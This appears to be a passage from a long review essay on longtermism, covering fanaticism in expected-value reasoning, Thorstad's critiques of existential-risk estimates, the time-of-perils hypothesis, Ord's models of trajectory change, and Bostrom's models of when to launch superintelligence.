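| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 100 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10^1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10^10,000 |
| 50,000 | 2 in 10^22 | 10^50,000 |

Each trade looks good, since you give up a thousandth of your chance for ten times the prize. But if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die at once, whereas stopping after ten trades would have given you a 99% chance of living ten billion years.

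There are three ways to respond:

- **Accept every trade.** Beckstead and Thomas call this "reckless". It is fanaticism.
- **Refuse a trade somewhere along the way.** They call this "timid". At some point you must turn down a slightly riskier gamble however much better the prize is. Offering a million times as many years instead of ten times would not change your mind.
- **Deny transitivity.** You could say that each gamble is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Someone could then charge you a penny for each trade, charge you another to return to the certain year, and start again.

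### What timidity costs

One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that a world with n good lives has a value of n ÷ (n + 10^12), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. If nobody else exists, 1,000 lives are worth about 10^-9. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a quintillion lives is worth at most 10^-12, so on this view we should save the thousand.

Now suppose that 10^18 people are living good lives in distant galaxies, and nothing we do affects them. The world's value is already close to the ceiling, so saving 1,000 more lives adds only about 10^-21 to it. The gamble adds about 5 × 10^-19 in expectation, 500 times as much as the safe option. Whether to save the thousand therefore depends on how many people live in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas count this kind of dependence among the drawbacks of timidity.

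They also object to the extreme caution that timid theories require. If we were certain of a future with 10^18 good lives, the formula would imply that we should not accept a two-in-a-million risk of losing it, whatever we stood to gain. Some people may think that sensible, but the same would hold even if the possible gain were a future a trillion times as large.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) concludes that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. It opens with a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which will save one life, and spending it on speculative research with a tiny chance of making vast numbers of blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson agrees that choosing the research seems fanatical.

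One of Wilkinson's objections to the moderate view is that it can judge two choices differently even when the odds and the ratio between the payoffs are the same. With the ceiling above, a 50% chance of 1,000 lives is better than 100 lives for certain, but a 50% chance of 10^16 lives is worse than 10^15 for certain.

Another objection is that some moderate theories can make you wait for information even when you already know what you will do with it, which seems odd. Suppose the best choice depends on how well life went in ancient Egypt. On these theories, you might have to choose the bednets until historians reported, even though you knew you would choose the research whatever they discovered.

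### Fanatics have problems too

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither argument from remote events persuasive. The general principles behind them, such as that distant and unaffected people should make no difference, also conflict with fanaticism, though restricted versions support it. Russell concludes that every consistent view in this area is strange.

Fanatics run into trouble with games that have no upper limit on the prize. In one such game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, saving 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected number of lives saved is infinite. But any actual result is finite, so someone who maximises expected value will be disappointed whatever happens. If they save 1,024 lives, they will want to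 exchange that result for a new game, even one in which every prize is one life smaller. They would make this exchange after any result, so they know before the first toss that they will end up with a worse game than the one they could have kept.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) treats this as a strong argument against full fanaticism. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the strongest forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

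*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) defends common sense more directly. Barrett argues that some objections to moderation work only against less plausible moderate theories, and that others apply equally to fanaticism. A theory can also be reliable in ordinary cases and fail in extreme ones. Barrett compares expected value to classical mechanics, which works well for objects of moderate size and speed but not for very small or very fast ones.

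### Ignoring small chances

The simplest moderate rule is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. It protects you from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet and relies on you to think there is some tiny probability that the promise is true.

A fixed threshold for ignoring small chances gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a million, and a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion lives. If we treat success on each of a thousand possible days as a separate outcome, each has a chance of about one in 100 million, and we ignore the whole benefit. A better rule ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of an option up to some total probability, so dividing them more finely makes no difference.

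Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring small chances: our evidence is often too coarse to estimate them. We know that the chance of 70 heads in a row from a fair coin is about 1 in 10^21. We have no comparable evidence about whether a mugger will keep their promise, so we might as well round that probability down to zero.

This is the best case for discounting tiny probabilities, because it explains why some deserve less attention than others. It applies less easily to preventing extinction. The estimate for $100 of pandemic spending is a share of the effect of a $250 billion programme, so if the programme has some effect, the average $100 does too.

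Extinction also differs from the mugging because its probability need not be small. A donor might reduce it from 10% to 9.9999999%, just as one vote slightly changes a candidate's substantial chance of winning. Tarsney points out that the usual rules for ignoring small probabilities do not apply to small changes in large ones.

A rule that ignores small changes in probability leads to circular preferences if it is strong enough to dismiss small reductions in extinction risk. Suppose one of 1,000 numbered lottery tickets will be drawn, and the rule ignores any change in probability of 0.1% or less. We get 1,000 offers. The first saves one life unless ticket 1 is drawn, in which case 999 people die. The second is the same for ticket 2, and so on. Under this rule, we should accept every offer, because each has a 99.9% chance of saving a life and we ignore the 0.1% chance of 999 deaths. But once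 we have accepted them all, we save 999 people and lose 999 whichever ticket is drawn, so a thousand supposed improvements leave us where we started.

### Tarsney's model of fading effects

Tarsney wanted to test whether longtermism fails because it is hard to make a predictable difference to the distant future. He built his model of how later events erode the benefit of preventing extinction, and used it to compare a donation to public health with one that slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the near future.

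Two kinds of event can end the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that we saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place. In both cases, the world from then on is much as it would have been without the donation. If such events have a constant probability r per year, the chance that the effect lasts for t years is about e^(-rt).

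If humanity stays on Earth with a steady population, the expected benefit is

increase in the chance of survival × value per year ÷ r.

Each $100 of pandemic spending lowers the risk by 2 × 10^-16. Under the restricted estimate, there are 100 million lives a year, so r must be no more than about one in a million for this spending to match the 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on bednets.

The calculation changes if humanity settles space. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed reaches eight times as many stars in twice the time, so its value grows with the cube of time. If we ignore the delay before settlement and the eventual death of the stars, the expected benefit is proportional to 6 ÷ r^4. Making r ten times smaller multiplies the benefit by 10 on Earth and by 10,000 in space.

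If humanity settles space, the long-term donation beats public health on Tarsney's main figures when r is below roughly one in 10,000 a year. Without settlement, r must be below roughly one in 100 million a year. The second threshold is so strict because he assumes a donation affects survival much less than the pandemic figure above implies.

We don't know r, and averaging over our uncertainty favours the long-term donation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is one in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is one in 100,000. The two possibilities contribute about equally to the expected benefit if humanity stays on Earth, but with space settlement the less likely one contributes about a million times as much.

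The case for longtermism is robust if we simply maximise expected value. But Tarsney also finds that, on some plausible views about the world, the case depends mainly on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. For example, if Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives comes from a 0.1% chance of 10^27 people in the Solar System, the 200 million lives they credit to $100 of pandemic spending amount to a 2 × 10^-19 chance of 10^27 lives. To accept longtermism, someone who rejects that gamble needs a better reason to expect a large and lasting future than that we cannot rule one out.

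### Are society's chances tiny?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities are not so small when a whole society acts. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and we don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that spending $1 billion on well-targeted AI safety work has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe, which is ten times the risk of dying on one of those trips.

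Their other examples fail this test. The $250 billion pandemic programme lowers the risk by about 1 in 2.2 million, and the asteroid survey lowered it by about 1 in 3 billion. The reply therefore depends on the AI estimate, for which there is no hard quantitative evidence.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, argues that the comparison with helmets fails anyway. A helmet costs little, and the value of one ordinary life is enough to justify wearing it. Fanaticism, by contrast, means giving up a large, certain good for the possibility of an astronomical one.

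If the AI estimate is roughly right, society can put AI safety ahead of bednets without relying on astronomical numbers of future lives. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth 80,000 lives, while the same $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000. For AI safety to do ten times as much good as nets, the future would need to contain 250 billion lives, or 25 centuries with ten billion lives in each. That is far less than even the restricted estimate of 10^14. Pandemic spending would need more than 10^15 future lives to do ten times as much good as nets.

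### One donor's share

The chances are much smaller for individuals. In the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion can reduce extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, and say that a $10,000 gift would then reduce it by one in ten billion. This appears to be a slip. A gift of $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion, so its share is

1/100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 billion.

Their answer follows if the total is $1 billion, the amount in their AI estimate. The difference hardly affects the argument, since both probabilities are far below those we normally act on. The closest everyday case they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They doubt that people wear seat belts on such drives for that reason.

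The worry is therefore most serious for the central example in Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper, a philanthropist with $10,000. By 2021 they thought the probabilities might be problematically small for individuals but not for society. They were inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust our intuitions about very small chances, which psychologists have found unreliable.

Perhaps individuals should consider what they can achieve together. If 100,000 people each keep $10,000 because donating it would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing catastrophe, they jointly give up a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* attributes an argument of this kind to Petra Kosonen. She thinks longtermism survives even if we discount small probabilities, because we should plausibly consider whether the group has a non-negligible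 chance of success. But a donor who cannot influence the others still controls only one gift, and it is not obvious why the gifts' combined chance of success should determine what the donor does with that one.

Tarsney has a different reply for individuals, which relies on our great uncertainty about the total welfare of all the humans and animals who have ever lived. Suppose this uncertainty spans the equivalent of a trillion human lives. Saving one life for certain then adds about one in a trillion to the chance that the world's total value exceeds any given level. A chance p of an astronomical benefit adds about p. If p is larger than one in a trillion, the long shot gives us a better chance of reaching every level of value, at least when extreme totals are not too improbable. Even a cautious person should then prefer it.

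GiveWell's cheapest way of saving a life costs about $3,500. Tarsney's assumptions imply that the same money, spent on reducing existential risk, has a chance of between 1.4 × 10^-15 and 3.5 × 10^-12 of securing an enormous future. These estimates fall on either side of one in a trillion, but he thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing existential risk. Someone who maximises expected value might also have to wear full protective equipment to work every day, in case they are carrying an unknown pathogen that could wipe out humanity. Tarsney thinks his argument doesn't require this, because the chance is too small.

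## Does the argument hold if existential risk stays high for centuries?

Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think it is very high. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is often less valuable when the risk is higher. If risk is high now and stays high, humanity will probably die out within a few centuries even if it survives this one, so surviving this century does not secure a vast future.

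Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, so his challenge does not depend on person-affecting views, discounting or doubts about tiny probabilities.

### A world with constant risk

The simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, rests on three assumptions: every century of human life has the same value, v; every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r; and every catastrophe causes human extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

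Let W be the value of the future. We survive this century with probability 1 − r. If we do, we gain v and then face the same prospects again, which are worth W. So

W = (1 − r) × (v + W), which gives W = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing any later risk.

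1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving this century is worth v + W, which equals v ÷ r.
3. The gain is (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

A 1% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth one hundredth of a century, and removing all of it would gain us only one century.

If the risk is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds the same expected time whether the risk is high or low. At 20% per century, the cut raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points, and the expected future after surviving is five centuries. At 2%, the cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but the expected future is 50 centuries. The expected gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points adds half a century when the risk is 0.2%,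 but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%.

These gains are still large by ordinary standards. With ten billion lives in a century, a 1% cut in existential risk is worth 100 million lives, and it would be more cost-effective than malaria nets if it cost less than $400 billion. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so.

He also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth almost 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk starts at 20%, even a 10% cut in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

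### A time of perils

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might go through such a period after inventing powerful technology.

Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. A 1% cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19.8%, so our chance of surviving it rises by 0.002. We then have an 80% chance of surviving the next century, after which we can expect about 10,000 safe ones. The gain is roughly

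0.002 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 16 centuries.

That is 1,600 times the value of the same cut when the risk stays at 20%. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks if the perils last longer or the later risk is higher. Each entry is the value, in centuries, of a 1% cut when the risk during the perils is 20%.

| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
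| 2 centuries | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 0.09 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 10 centuries | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

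When the dangerous period is short, the usual intuition that higher risk makes reducing it more valuable is correct again. If the risk in the two dangerous centuries were 2% instead of 20%, a 1% cut would be worth about two centuries instead of 16. So a longtermist can consistently think that risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable, but only if they also predict that risk will soon fall and stay low.

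Bostrom's comparison depends on the same prediction. He valued a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at 10 million years of delay. If risk stays constant at 20% a century, that reduction is worth about five years of delay. Constant risk works like a discount rate, in this case about 0.22% a year, so a critic can give the far future less weight without claiming that later people matter less.

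### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to particular calculations.

Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, but he calculated this from 10^16 future lives spread over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. People today can influence the risk in this century, and perhaps in the next few, but they can hardly change the total risk over a billion years.

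Bostrom's multiplication is correct if later risks are negligible. If every century has a 20% risk, the same cut in this century's risk saves 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Keeping the total low would also require extraordinary cooperation between generations. If our generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

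Preventing one kind of catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Greaves and MacAskill base their pandemic figure on work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad keeps Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme and its 1% cut in biological risk, but adds background risk from other dangers, bringing the total to 20% a century. He then also assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only this century. The table shows the cost of each extra year of life.

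| Chance of a biological catastrophe per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | Cut limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,100 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |

Thorstad puts the cost of malaria nets at about $100 per year of life saved. Most of the original estimates beat that figure, but none in the last column do.

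A planet may hold far fewer people than it could support. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many rich countries the average is well below two. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for a future confined to Earth is 10^14, more than 3,000 times as many.

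Groups that have large families might reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children do not reliably inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Still, we can infer little about the next million years from trends over a few centuries. A 1% chance that the population stays near ten billion for that long is enough for 10^12 expected lives. Thorstad adds that digital minds might expand much more readily than people if someone programmed them to value expansion.

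He makes a similar correction to Tarsney's model of space settlement, in which humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers need a thousand years to fill each new planet before they move on, expansion is 20 times slower. The long-term donation then beats public health only if extinction risk is below about 0.15% a century. Without that delay, a risk of 1.3% was low enough.

### Which of Greaves and MacAskill's figures change?

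Newberry's scenarios, on which Greaves and MacAskill rely, leave out the danger that we destroy ourselves. The next table adds that danger to the Earth-only estimate. It shows how many lives after this century are gained for each $100 spent. For comparison, malaria nets save about 0.025 lives per $100.

| Risk in later centuries | AI safety | Spaceguard Survey | Pandemic spending |
|---|---|---|---|
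| None counted (as published) | 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 0.000007 |
| 20% for one more century, then 0.01% | 50 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

If existential risk stays at 20%, AI safety work does less than twice as much good as bed nets, which is too little to meet the benefit ratio. If the risk is high only for a short "time of perils", the result is half the published figure. A constant risk of 1% also meets the ratio, but only because of the AI estimate.

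The argument is harder to defeat if we use the larger estimates. Thorstad calculates that a constant 20% risk reduces the Solar System scenario from 10^27 lives to 4 × 10^19. If we give that scenario a 0.1% chance, as before, pandemic spending still saves about 7 lives per $100, nearly 300 times as many as nets. But this assumes that the Solar System is already full. If filling it takes ten centuries, we have only an 11% chance of lasting that long, and the figure falls to 0.8 lives per $100. If it takes a hundred centuries, the figure is almost zero. Someone who expects high risk to continue can still accept the argument if they think humanity might settle space on a huge scale very soon.

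The case for investing money for a century hardly changes, because a 20% risk of extinction reduces the investment's expected value by only a fifth.

### Why might the risk fall?

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord suggests that civilisation as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce risk quickly or by enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but in the example above the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000. A government might become more patient by appointing someone to speak for future generations, but voters could reject large sacrifices for people in the distant future.

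Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can itself produce dangerous technology, such as methods for deflecting asteroids.

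Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends its resources in the best way. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its economic model, a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. This could make a dangerous period last longer. To counteract the effect, the paper recommends binding international agreements, including coordination on AI safety.

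Space settlement would protect us from disasters that strike a single planet, but Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000. Most of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk comes from human activity. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Settling other star systems would give better protection because of the distances between them, but he thinks that is many millennia away.

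A reader of Thorstad's forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that constant risk is implausible for a large civilisation, because the chance of extinction falls exponentially with the number of parts that survive or fail independently. If ten settlements each have an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is about one in ten million. But if a disaster that destroys every settlement has a 1% chance per century, the total risk cannot fall below 1%, however many settlements there are.

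*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) suggests why such a disaster might not spread. It argues that an advanced civilisation could plausibly defend a star system even against a much stronger attacker, because of the distances and the difficulty of hitting targets light years away. This argument applies better to war between settlements than to a dangerous AI that the settlers bring with them. The article adds that widespread settlement might come soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. If so, Thorstad's many millennia could be far too long.

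### Could superintelligence end the perils?

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* leaves AI aside because, Thorstad says, it raises too many questions for one paper. This is the most important gap in his case, since many longtermists expect AI to cause much of the present danger and also to end it. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a report by the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. One of his reasons is that aligned AI, meaning AI with the goals its designers intended, would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. He thinks we have a better than even chance of reaching such a secure state.

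MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a society might become that stable. A government could give an AGI the task of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Like Bostrom, MacAskill expects less upheaval from new inventions once little is left to discover. He answers the objection that history has always been turbulent by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles.

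These mechanisms could keep risk low for a very long time, but they would work just as well for a dictator. A safe future is worth little if the regime that makes it safe also makes life bad, and the figure of 16 centuries depends on later centuries being as good as this one. MacAskill also argues that another species or aliens might replace us if we died out, which could reduce the value of preventing human extinction by about 75%. That would cut the 16 centuries to four, a small change compared with the difference that a time of perils makes.

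Rethink Priorities divides the AI version of the hypothesis into 18 premises. They include that dangerous AI is a serious threat, that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, and that the resulting future will be long and good. Rethink Priorities assigns no probabilities to the premises but considers it reasonable to have low confidence in the whole set. If all 18 were necessary and independent, a probability of 90% for each would give 15% overall, and 75% for each would give about 0.6%. But they are probably not independent, since an AI that can solve one problem may well solve others, and Rethink Priorities accepts that some may be unnecessary.

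A longtermist does not need to think the time of perils hypothesis likely. Suppose we give a 1% chance to the short time of perils in the last table and otherwise expect a 20% risk for ever. On the Earth-only estimate, AI safety work then saves about 0.5 lives per $100, some twenty times as many as nets. With a 0.1% chance, it saves 0.09, less than four times as many. If we add space settlement, a much smaller probability is enough to give AI safety work a large advantage over nets, though that brings back the worry about fanaticism.

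The risk must also stay low. Suppose it falls to 0.01% but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred. Humanity can then expect fewer than 500 further centuries instead of 10,000, and a 1% cut in today's risk is worth 0.8 centuries instead of 16. In the podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that the time of perils is among the most speculative views in effective altruism, and that such views lack the kind of evidence he admired in the movement's work on global health.

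## Is it better to reach advanced technology sooner or more safely?

*Astronomical Waste* is named for the value lost by delaying technological progress, but Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. That leaves open how much there is to gain from reaching advanced technology sooner, and whether safety still matters more than speed for people alive today, who may die before the benefits come.

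### Faster progress in the 2019 paper

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill listed faster progress as one possible way to improve the far future. Suppose a new technology brings the world in 2029 to the level of development it would have reached in 2030 without it, and progress then continues as before. As long as conditions keep improving, people at each later date are slightly better off than people at that date would otherwise have been.

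Added up over the whole of history, the effect is to replace one year at today's level with one more year at the final level. If the population stays constant and people's capacity for well-being does not change, Greaves and MacAskill expect well-being to level off within a few thousand years, which makes the gain fairly modest. But suppose that civilisation ends with 10^17 people in the Milky Way, living lives ten times as good as ours. They calculate that one extra year in that state is worth over 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone alive today. (On their figures, it is closer to a million times.)

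A footnote adds that we get the extra year only if civilisation ends at a date that our progress does not affect. If progress also brings forward whatever finally destroys us, we just lose a year at today's level.

The 2021 version has no section on progress, and it is unclear why. One possible reason is that the later argument needs only one kind of action with large enough far-future benefits, and preventing extinction avoids the difficulty described in that footnote.

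### The area under the curve

The same difficulty is central to Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Ord draws a graph with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment up the side. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by its length. This works for any theory that gives each period a value and adds the values up, but not for one that averages welfare over everyone who will ever live.

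Ord distinguishes four simple ways to change the curve. The table gives the value of each when humanity's end date stays fixed:

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens earlier by a fixed time | Time gained × (final level − present level) |
| Speed-up | Everything happens faster by a fixed percentage | Share of time saved × length of the future × (final level − average level) |
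| Gain | Every later moment is better by a fixed amount | Amount × length of the future |
| Enhancement | Every later moment is better by a fixed percentage | Percentage × average level × length of the future |

Saving a work of art that would otherwise be lost forever could be a gain. Improving humanity's values just before they become locked in could be an enhancement. Real speed-ups are harder to find, because most discoveries would have come eventually. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks its first inventors probably achieved only an advancement.

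To see what an advancement is worth, suppose humanity has five centuries left and their values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. We can move progress forward by a century:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| A century ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| A century ahead, end a century earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | 13 |

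If we advance progress by a century and the end date stays fixed, we exchange a century worth 1 for one worth 4. If the end also comes a century earlier, we lose the century worth 1 and gain nothing. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since you reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

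The benefit in the second row would still be 3 even if the final level lasted another thousand centuries. An advancement therefore does not become more valuable just because the future is longer, but a gain or an enhancement does.

Faster progress would not change when humanity ends if we last until the Sun burns out or an asteroid we cannot stop hits us, but it would bring the end forward if we eventually invent something that destroys us. Ord does not say which is more likely, and he does not conclude that progress is bad. He thinks its advocates need to answer that question, or else argue for advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as better institutions ahead of more powerful weapons.

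Faster progress might also shorten our exposure to a danger that better technology would remove. An advancement could then be good even if it brought later dangers forward. Ord is cautious about this reply because natural extinction risk is small and progress seems to be creating larger risks.

Bostrom's 2003 argument that delay is wasteful assumes that the future ends at a fixed time, because the stars burn out however fast technology advances. If civilisations instead tend to end through their own inventions, a year's delay wastes nothing, because the same history happens a year later, after an extra year like the present one.

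Even if humanity's end date is fixed, Ord thinks it is hard for an advancement to do as much good as reducing existential risk. Raising our chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%. If humanity could last a million years, mostly at a level far above today's, an advancement would have to bring progress forward by about 12,500 years to do as much good. Ord thinks advancing all progress by one year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

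### People who may not live to see it

The argument so far has not depended on who enjoys the benefits. In Section IV of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a utilitarian who holds a person-affecting view.

If nobody now alive will survive long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would deprive each of today's people of the rest of an ordinary life. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people, or 240 billion years in all. He thought this loss comparable to other great problems such as poverty and disease, so a utilitarian who counts only people now alive should regard existential risk as very important but not overriding.

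The stakes are much higher if some people alive today might live to benefit. Bostrom argued that we should give this a probability of at least about 1%, because medicine might learn to reverse ageing and technological forecasts are unreliable. Survivors might then enjoy billions of years of experience. He was unsure how much all those resources would be worth to one person, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But he saw no clear reason why longer life and greater mental powers would lose value in the same way.

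On these assumptions, people alive today could miss the benefits either because a catastrophe kills everyone or because they die of old age first. A total utilitarian has little reason to worry about the second, because other people will enjoy the future instead, but a person-affecting utilitarian has reason to worry about both and so has to balance speed against safety.

In Bostrom's comparison for total utilitarians, removing one percentage point of existential risk was worth more than 10 million years of delay. For existing people, it is worth a little over one year, if living to see advanced technology is worth vastly more than an ordinary life. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay deprives existing people of roughly 0.8% of the benefit of that technology, while a percentage point of existential risk deprives them of 1%.

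### Bostrom's timing model

More than twenty years later, Bostrom examined this trade-off for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He was responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and therefore want a worldwide ban on developing it. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

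His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and they live another 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

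A choice between now and never makes launching look better than it should, because we could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait. Each year of waiting reduces the risk by a fixed percentage of its current level, but some people die in the meantime. The best delay depends on the risk of launching now and on how quickly it falls:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
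|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast.

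Bostrom then separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk of launching today would be 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If we could also choose when it arrives, it would be best to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

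The best launch date varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would favour a later launch. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80%, cutting mortality to the level of healthy young people lengthens the best pause from about two years to more than seven.

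The short delays in Bostrom's model depend heavily on his simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. If we put 0.8% into his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to eleven years. This overcorrects, because today's people will die at a higher rate as they get older, but it shows that the model greatly exaggerates the harm of waiting a few years.

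### Objections to the model

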